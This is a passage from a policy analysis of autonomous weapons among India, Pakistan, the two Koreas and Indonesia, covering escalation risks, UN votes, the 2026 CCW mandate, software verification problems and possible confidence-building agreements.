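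Autonomous weapons seem to help the defender on the ground. Kempkey and colleagues point out that in Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance have led to ruinous losses in massed attacks by armoured vehicles. An attacker has to move in the open, where a munition can find it, while a defender can stay hidden. If the same holds for autonomous munitions, an Indian armoured thrust into Pakistan or a North Korean one towards Seoul would become less tempting.

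In the air, autonomous weapons may instead give the attacker an advantage. Radar-hunting munitions help an attacker clear a path for aircraft and missiles. They work best on the first night, before the defender has moved its radars or switched them off, so they reward whoever strikes first. Guns that fire automatically at incoming drones reduce that advantage if they are cheap enough to protect most of the likely targets.

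Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2026 RAND assessment that found large quantities of cheap uncrewed weapons may become better value, giving an advantage to countries with more industry. Among these rivals, those countries are India and South Korea. Their weaker opponents, Pakistan and North Korea, have nuclear weapons to fall back on.

### How small wars feed the larger competition

The damage might not stay in the region. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, published in August 2026, Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars that are not fought between great powers add much to the risk of catastrophe. The category includes wars between a great power and a lesser one, such as Russia's war in Ukraine. They describe the direct route to a great-power war as a chain:

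risk = number of lesser wars × chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance that the war then escalates × (1 − chance that somebody calms it down)

The paper does not put numbers on this chain of events, but an invented example shows that the risk is most sensitive to the chance of calming things down. With ten wars a decade, a 20% chance that great powers get involved on opposing sides, a 10% chance that this escalates and a 90% chance of calming things down, there would be 0.02 great-power wars a decade. If faster weapons cut that last chance from 90% to 80%, the risk doubles. The Cold War had dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the superpowers, which the paper attributes partly to leaders having hours to decide.

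A second model covers indirect effects. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises, and the chance that a crisis becomes a war, by a factor for how much lesser wars unsettle the world. Lesser wars do this partly by serving as testing grounds for weapons. In 2024, Ukrainian software that scans drone video flagged about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and Russia's Lancet munitions carry processors from the American company Nvidia to recognise targets. Other armed forces watched and moved money into similar weapons.

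Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, and likely that they intensify competition between great powers. They are much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely, and call the increase "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". They rate their confidence in the direction of each change, not its size. They also accept that much of the spending might have happened anyway as ordinary modernisation.

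If the paper is right, middle powers can influence the great powers as well as be influenced by them. A war in which Indian and Pakistani autonomous weapons performed well would make American and Chinese restraint harder to achieve. The paper adds that arms races seem most dangerous within an existing rivalry. It is referring to the United States and China, but India and Pakistan are also rivals, as are the two Koreas.

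### A crisis between India and Pakistan

Suppose that India blamed Pakistan for another attack on civilians in Kashmir, and that both countries owned large stocks of autonomous munitions. India's leaders might order a first strike sooner than they did in 2025, because they would not be risking pilots. Pakistan's leaders might find the loss of a few drones easy to ignore, and both governments could stop there. This hopeful scenario relies on Lin-Greenberg's finding.

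Autonomous weapons could leave these states worse off by attacking in response to defensive moves. If radar-hunting munitions had been waiting overhead in autonomous mode when Pakistan's decoys arrived in May 2025, each Indian crew that turned on its radar to defend itself would have set off an attack. Lin-Greenberg expects governments to find drone losses easier to hide, which helps them avoid retaliating. But secrecy could also make a conflict worse. Pakistan's denial of its own drone raids in 2025 made India's reply look unprovoked to Pakistanis.

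Pakistan's nuclear launchers are the larger worry. Pakistan's missiles can reach Indian cities in minutes, so slower munitions would not shorten the warning of a nuclear attack. But India's munitions could make Pakistani generals doubt that their launchers would survive a week of conventional war. Horowitz's argument implies that the generals would then disperse the launchers early, give local officers more authority or rely more on automatic warning, each of which raises the chance of an accident. India would then be less safe because of a weapon it may want mainly for attacking Chinese bases.

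If automatic guns let India shoot down 600 drones in a night without losing anyone, its leaders would have less reason to retaliate. India and its adversary would probably both be safer if both had good automatic defences and neither had munitions that search for launchers. Each would still have to prevent its guns from firing at airliners.

### A crisis in Korea

North Korea flew drones into the South in 2022, and the South flew drones into the North in 2024, but neither led to a battle. By contrast, when North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force, though it did not strike. These cases fit Lin-Greenberg's argument, including the point about moral hazard, since neither Korea would have sent pilots on such flights so lightly.

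Weapons that hunt launchers would be at least as dangerous on the Korean peninsula as in South Asia. South Korea already plans to destroy the North's missiles before they fire if an attack looks imminent, and munitions that can find mobile launchers would make that plan more practical. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not necessarily mean that a machine would decide, but it shows how little Kim Jong Un trusts his forces to survive a first strike. By Horowitz's reasoning, Kim is the most likely of these states' leaders to automate something that should stay under human control.

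South Korea might nevertheless prefer a peninsula where both sides have autonomous weapons to one where neither does. Without them, its shrinking army would have to hold off the North's much larger one. Munitions that stop tanks in the valleys north of Seoul could replace some of the missing soldiers without threatening Pyongyang. A treaty that banned all autonomous weapons could therefore leave South Korea worse off than if both sides built munitions of this kind. North Korea, however, would probably see them as cover for an invasion.

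### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compares a crisis where both sides have autonomous weapons with the same crisis where both have remotely piloted ones. RAND's players had autonomous systems, but the published findings do not include a matching game without them. Lin-Greenberg compared drones with crewed aircraft, and Payne replaced the leaders instead of the weapons. The central assumption of the arms-race argument is therefore untested, even in a game.

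A test would not be very expensive. Researchers could give retired Indian and Pakistani officers, or South Korean ones, the same crisis and randomly assign whether the munitions on both sides needed a person's approval. They could then count the teams that struck first, the teams that moved nuclear weapons and the teams that found a way to stop. If Indian and Pakistani officers refused to sit in the same room, each team could play against a script, as Lin-Greenberg's teams did.

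## What limits have these states accepted, and what limits could hold?

Apart from rules on landmines, none of the four states has accepted a binding limit written for autonomous weapons. India and South Korea belong to the CCW, the treaty under which the Geneva talks are held, but Indonesia and North Korea do not. In November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to spend two more years working on an "instrument" that may or may not be binding. Rivals such as India and Pakistan would probably learn more about each other from limits they can check by watching, such as a drone-free zone along a border, than from promises about software.

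### How they voted

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The full Assembly votes on the same text a few weeks later, but neither vote is binding.

The 2023 votes below come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and the 2025 votes from its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Both name the states that voted no or abstained, so "probably yes" means that a state is not named, though it may have been absent. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists every vote. For 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) names the five opponents but not the nine states that abstained, so "not opposed" covers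 every state except those five, including the abstainers.

| | First Committee, Nov 2023 | General Assembly, Dec 2024 | General Assembly, Dec 2025 | First Committee, Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes–no–abstained | 164–5–8 | 166–3–15 | 164–6–7 | 163–5–9 |
| India | No | Abstained | Probably yes | Not opposed |
| South Korea | Probably yes | Yes | Probably yes | Not opposed |
| North Korea | Abstained | No | No | No |
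| Indonesia | Probably yes | Yes | Probably yes | Not opposed |
| Pakistan | Probably yes | Yes | Probably yes | Not opposed |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Not opposed |

The committee and Assembly totals differ partly because delegations miss votes. In 2024 the committee's count was 161–3–13, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, then voted yes in the Assembly. In 2025 the committee's count was 156–5–8, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

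India has moved furthest towards the majority. In 2023 it opposed the whole text and was the only state to vote against two of its paragraphs. One affirmed that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. The other expressed concern about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict. India also opposed a paragraph citing the UN Human Rights Council, so it may have disliked bringing human rights into arms control, but that does not explain its vote against the arms race paragraph.

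The wording of the resolutions also changed. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to every state. In 2025 the sponsors dropped such talks and asked the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation", which disappointed campaigners, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). India prefers the CCW, so the new wording may explain why it stopped abstaining in 2025. That preference cannot explain why India went from voting no to abstaining in 2024, because the text moved further from the CCW that year.

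### The reasons they give

India has long argued that the CCW, where it has a veto, is the right place for these talks and that a binding treaty would be premature. India's record on landmines suggests that it might accept CCW rules on how it builds and sells autonomous weapons, provided it can keep them. It belongs to the CCW's protocol on mines, which an Indian delegate said in 2023 allows for the defence needs of states with long borders. India has made all its anti-personnel mines detectable and has a moratorium on exporting them.

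Pakistan was the first government to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, in 2013, and in 2023 it proposed a treaty in Geneva. Its diplomats argue that such weapons would make leaders more willing to use force and would destabilise tense regions. A ban would also suit Pakistan because India has a much larger arms industry. Both motives may be real, but neither proves that Pakistan would give up these weapons if other countries did not. Like India, it has not joined the landmine treaty, and it sent hundreds of drones into India in May 2025.

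South Korea votes with the majority but prefers rules based on the existing laws of war. In 2023 it joined the United States, Japan and a few other allies in proposing draft articles based on those laws. By the last morning of the experts' session in September 2026, only South Korea, Russia and the United States had spoken ten or more times, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). South Korea's army hopes to replace about 16,000 border guards with AI surveillance, so it has good reason to care how a treaty defines human control.

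Indonesia supports a binding treaty, often through the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. A treaty would require little of Indonesia, which has no autonomous munitions, and more of richer navies.

North Korea has said less about its position. India, Indonesia, China and the United States all explained their votes in the committee in 2025, but North Korea is not on Reaching Critical Will's list of states that did. That December it also voted against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems. The United States, Britain and France voted against it too, though all three have promised such control, so the vote is not good evidence that Kim Jong Un plans to automate a launch.

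The American position changed with the president. In 2023 the US delegate supported the resolution but opposed any process that might compete with the CCW. In 2025 the Trump administration voted no, and it also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that the United States had backed in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the administration's objection to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". China's abstentions fit its policy of supporting a ban on a very narrow class of weapons.

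Support for a treaty is weaker among the governments that are most active in the talks. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument, about two-thirds of the UN's members. Of the 26 states that spoke most often in Geneva in March 2026, only 13 were in favour.

### Pledges without legal force

South Korea has accepted more voluntary commitments than the other three. It co-hosted the second of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce non-binding texts on matters such as obeying the laws of war and testing military AI. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that about sixty countries endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts, but only 35 endorsed the February 2026 text. South Korea signed all three. The United States signed the first two, China only the first, and India none.

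The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is similar. Its signatories promise to train their personnel, test their systems and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty states have joined, including South Korea. India, Indonesia, North Korea, Pakistan and China have not.

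A state could keep all of these promises and still deploy a munition that selects its own targets. The texts mainly help allies trust each other's equipment. They do not bring together the rivals that most need reassurance, since South Korea signed without North Korea.

Horowitz and Kahn see more potential in the summits. They note that middle powers (the Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and Spain) have run them from the start, and they want these countries to continue without waiting for Washington or Beijing. Armed forces want to know how to use AI safely, so officers may attend meetings about testing even if they would avoid meetings about a ban. Such meetings could also produce confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival. But that would require India and Pakistan, or China, to take part seriously.

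### What the Geneva conference decided

Governments went to the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 with two plans for a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a finished draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft by the end. By September, 76 states had said the experts' text was a good enough basis for negotiations. Of these, 70 were CCW members, more than half of the treaty's members.

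Russia and the United States had already weakened that text. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability would have mattered for checking compliance because it means being able to reconstruct who or what made a decision.

The most detailed account of the conference is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. It relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. Løvold writes that a clear majority supported a protocol early in the week, and that by Thursday evening other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

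The majority then made concessions through Friday night. At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The agreed mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The experts may recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol, according to A News. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, therefore said that the path to a binding agreement was still open. Because the mandate requires consensus, Russia and the United States would both have to agree.

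Løvold does not name India or South Korea among the objectors, but this is weak evidence that either would accept a treaty. A government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it, and it can vote yes in New York knowing that the talks in Geneva will stall. If the United States and Russia stopped objecting, India would have to show whether it wanted a protocol. The United States might therefore reveal more about the middle powers' intentions by dropping its objections than by holding back from building autonomous weapons.

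### Why software is hard to check

If Pakistan invited Indian officers to confirm that one of its munitions attacks only when an operator approves, they would want to see the munition's software. But the software would also show them what the munition looks for, and they could use that knowledge to disguise India's radars or tanks. Pakistan would have a good military reason to refuse to show it, even if the munition did require approval.

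The officers would also need to know that the other munitions ran the same software. A program can reduce any file to a short string of characters, called a cryptographic hash, that changes completely if somebody alters the file. If the hashes from twenty munitions chosen at random matched the hash of the inspected copy, and the officers trusted the device that read the hashes, they could be fairly sure that all twenty had carried the same software that day. But Pakistan could install a different version after the officers left.

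Software that waits for an operator to approve an attack and software that attacks if the operator doesn't respond within a few seconds could share nearly all their code, so an inspector who found the first would know that the second was easy to make. Inspections work better when cheating takes long enough for somebody to notice. Rebuilding a dismantled missile factory takes months or years, but loading new software might take minutes.

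### What outsiders could observe instead

Outsiders can roughly count operators and control stations. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to examine and approve each attack, and the munitions can stay in the air for half an hour. One operator could approve 15 attacks in that time, and five could approve 75. A unit with five control stations and a thousand munitions therefore could not launch most of the munitions at once and have a person approve every strike. It might still launch them in small groups or send them to fixed coordinates, so the count would give a rival reason to ask questions but would not prove that the unit planned to attack without human approval.

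Exercises provide other clues. If an army jams its own radio links in training and its munitions still hit moving vehicles, the munitions have at least terminal guidance and perhaps more. Foreign observers could watch who gives the orders and whether operators ever call off an attack. An army could stage all this for visitors, but it would find it harder to train thousands of soldiers to fight one way and then expect them to fight another way in war.

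The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that each weapon system keep a sealed record of what its sensors detected and what its operator did. The army could give a neutral body the hash of each record soon after a mission, while keeping the record itself. If another state complained about an attack, the army would release that record, and anyone could check whether it matched the hash.

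This would prove that nobody had changed the record since the army handed over the hash. The record could still have been falsified before then, and the army might not have submitted one for every mission. The check could still help India and Pakistan after a single disputed strike, when each government has to decide within hours whether the other meant to attack. In a war with thousands of strikes a day, neither side would be likely to cooperate.

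### Making restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their subject is very different from loitering munitions, but the methods they take from international relations research apply to any promise a state wants others to believe.

One method is "tying hands", which means making a promise more damaging to break. A government might announce to its own parliament that an officer will approve every strike on people, or write the rule into law. It would then suffer politically if it changed its mind. This would work better in South Korea or India, where an opposition could embarrass the government, than in North Korea. Even in South Korea and India the damage might be small, because voters seldom punish leaders for breaking a promise to an enemy.

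A firmer method is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes the promise difficult or impossible to break. An army could build munitions whose warheads arm only when a separate chip receives an operator's coded signal. To get round this, technicians would have to open each munition and replace the chip. If that took half an hour each, a hundred technicians would need more than six working days to convert 10,000 munitions, and a rival might notice in that time.

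The munition would also be useless whenever jamming blocked the signal. That weakness might make a rival believe the promise, but it would also make generals oppose it. Drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, like those North Korea exhibited in October 2026, partly solve this problem because they cannot be jammed, so an army gives up less by keeping a person in the loop. But the cable limits the drone's range, so a long-range munition like the one India wants could not use it.

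Patell and Guest also describe two reasons why a sincere promise may fail. First, a state's power can grow until a penalty that once deterred it no longer does. This is a serious problem for a state that might dominate the world with AI, but much less so for one that would gain a somewhat better munition. Second, governments change. The United States switched its vote on autonomous weapons from yes to no within a year, and South Korea has reversed its policy towards the North with nearly every change of ruling party. A rival will therefore trust a promise more if the next government would need time, money and visible work to undo it.

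### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want binding rules can negotiate them elsewhere without Russia's consent. They could hold their own conference, as the governments that banned landmines did, or the General Assembly could start negotiations by a vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Løvold thinks they will now have to go elsewhere. According to A News, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants them to "find a way to deliver" on the committee's vote of October 2026, though it did not say where they should negotiate.

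Indonesia would probably join a treaty banning autonomous weapons. It belongs to both the landmine treaty and the nuclear ban treaty, which had 74 parties by October 2025. India and the two Koreas belong to neither. Pakistan would have a difficult choice if India stayed out. Joining would bind Pakistan but not India, while refusing would show how much Pakistan's support for a ban depends on India.

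A treaty of this kind would reassure Indonesia mainly about neighbours it does not fear much, such as the Philippines, which co-sponsored the 2025 resolution. It would not change what India expects of Pakistan or China, or what either Korea expects of the other. It also might not stop exports. Turkey, Indonesia's main supplier of armed drones, abstained in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 votes, and Israel has moved from abstaining to voting no. If both sellers stayed out, the treaty could still forbid its members to buy from them.

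States that feel threatened might hesitate to accept limits even if they like the idea. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained in the UN General Assembly in 2024. Of the six, only Poland abstained again a year later, but that resolution called for less. A treaty would require more of them, and four of the six have since given notice that they would leave the landmine treaty.

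The treaty's best chance of affecting non-members is through stigma, as with landmines. A South Korean company might lose European customers if it sold munitions that most of Europe had banned. But stigma develops slowly, and it may not last through a war in which the weapons prove useful.

### A ban on weapons that target people

A narrower rule would forbid autonomous weapons that target people and allow those that attack radars, missiles or ships. The Red Cross wants this ban, plus a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and restrictions on the rest. The narrower rule would let India keep its Harops and navies keep their automatic guns, so these states would give up much less.

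A state that gives up less can hold back with less certainty that its rival will too. In the assurance game, a state that scored 0 for holding back while its rival built had to believe there was at least a two-thirds chance that the rival would hold back. If being cheated on this narrower rule does less harm and scores 1.5, the threshold falls to one-third. The scores are invented, but munitions that hunt radars can destroy a country's air defences in a night, while weapons that hunt infantry would do their damage more slowly.

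The rule would mostly reassure governments that already want a person to approve such attacks but worry about being the only ones to require it. South Korea has been in that position since it kept a soldier in charge of its sentry gun. Pakistan would be much less reassured, because it worries more that India might find its nuclear launchers, which are vehicles and so fall outside the rule.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have to allow attacks on military vehicles, even though they have people in them. Its drafters would have to forbid software that identifies targets by human shape, face or body heat. An army might then call a weapon "anti-vehicle" and use it against soldiers near a vehicle. Investigators could at least look for a pattern, because an army would struggle to explain a munition that repeatedly struck people far from any vehicle.

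Another objection is that weapons that hunt people may be more militarily valuable than the comparison with blinding lasers implies, since soldiers in Ukraine use small drones against infantry every day. South Korea, with its shrinking army, might accept the rule for its border guard posts in peacetime and abandon it once a war started.

### India's agreements with Pakistan and China

India and Pakistan have kept several modest agreements even when relations between them were very bad. One, signed in 1988, bars them from attacking each other's nuclear installations and requires them to exchange lists of those installations every 1 January. They have exchanged the lists every year since 1992, including in January 2026, less than eight months after they fought each other with drones and missiles.

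A 2005 agreement requires India and Pakistan to give each other at least three days' notice before testing a ballistic missile. They may not launch a test within 40 km of the border or aim it to land within 75 km of the border. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile, which landed in Pakistan without killing anyone. India did not publicly acknowledge the accident for two days.

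The agreement does not cover loitering munitions either. India and Pakistan could extend it to any uncrewed weapon with a range above, say, 100 km, which would make both less likely to mistake a test for an attack. Pakistan would still not know how an Indian munition chooses its targets, so notification would reduce its fear of a surprise attack much more than its doubts about autonomy. Pakistan might gain more than India because it has less space to move its forces out of range.

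A 1991 agreement between India and Pakistan keeps each country's combat aircraft at least 10 km from the other's airspace, but its list of aircraft does not mention drones. If drones were added, any drone close to the border in peacetime would be either lost or hostile, and a radar crew could follow it for longer before deciding whether to fire. The governments could also promise never to fly radar-hunting munitions near the border in autonomous mode. Radar would show each side the munitions but not their mode, so a rule that kept these munitions away from the border altogether would be easier to check.

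Pakistan's fear for its nuclear launchers is harder to ease. The 1988 agreement works because reactors don't move and each side already knows about the other's. Pakistan could not list its mobile launchers without helping India find them. India could promise not to attack them with conventional weapons, but Pakistan could not test that promise before a war.

None of this would reduce India's doubts about China. The two countries have their own agreements, including one from 1996 that forbids either side to open fire within 2 km of the disputed line between them. When their soldiers fought in the Galwan valley in June 2020, at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died, but the soldiers used clubs and stones and nobody fired a gun. Both sides kept to the rule probably in part because everyone present could have seen a violation. Violations of a ban on armed drones near the line would be almost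 as easy to see, but the ban would lose much of its value if either army could launch a munition with a 1,000 km range from far behind the line.

### The Korean no-fly zone

The two Koreas have already tried a limit on drones. In September 2018 they signed a military agreement that banned drones within 10 km of the border in the west and 15 km in the east, with wider zones for crewed aeroplanes. They also stopped artillery drills near the border, and each withdrew 11 guard posts from the demilitarised zone. That December, soldiers from each side walked across the border to inspect the other's abandoned posts.

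These rules restricted where a weapon could be, which radar operators and soldiers can check without knowing anything about its software. The zone also gave them time to identify a drone before it reached the border. A drone flying at 180 km/h takes three to five minutes to cross the zone, so a crew that detects it at the outer edge has that long. With a few minutes instead of a few seconds, South Korea has less reason to let its guns fire automatically.

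The agreement had weaknesses even while it lasted. North Korea flew five small drones into the South in December 2022, and the South failed to shoot any down. South Korean officials later alleged that the North had left the underground parts of its guard posts intact, so inspectors may have missed even bunkers. Some South Korean officers also complained that the agreement's no-fly zone kept their drones from watching North Korean artillery.

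The military agreement between the two Koreas collapsed after North Korea launched a satellite in November 2023. The South responded by suspending the agreement's no-fly zone so that it could resume surveillance, and the North abandoned the whole agreement a day later. In June 2024, the South suspended the rest after the North sent balloons carrying rubbish across the border. South Korean President Lee Jae Myung promised in August 2025 to restore the agreement step by step.

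A new version could keep attack drones out of the zone but allow unarmed surveillance drones, perhaps on flight paths announced in advance. That would address the officers' complaint, though each side would need to tell the two kinds apart. It would mainly reduce both governments' fear of a sudden attack across the border. It would not make up for the South's shortage of conscripts, and Kim would still worry about missiles and munitions South Korea could launch from well outside the zone.

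South Korea could also keep its own drones out without waiting for a reply. Kim would have more reason to believe this than another statement in New York, because North Korean radar crews could check it and the South would lose some surveillance.
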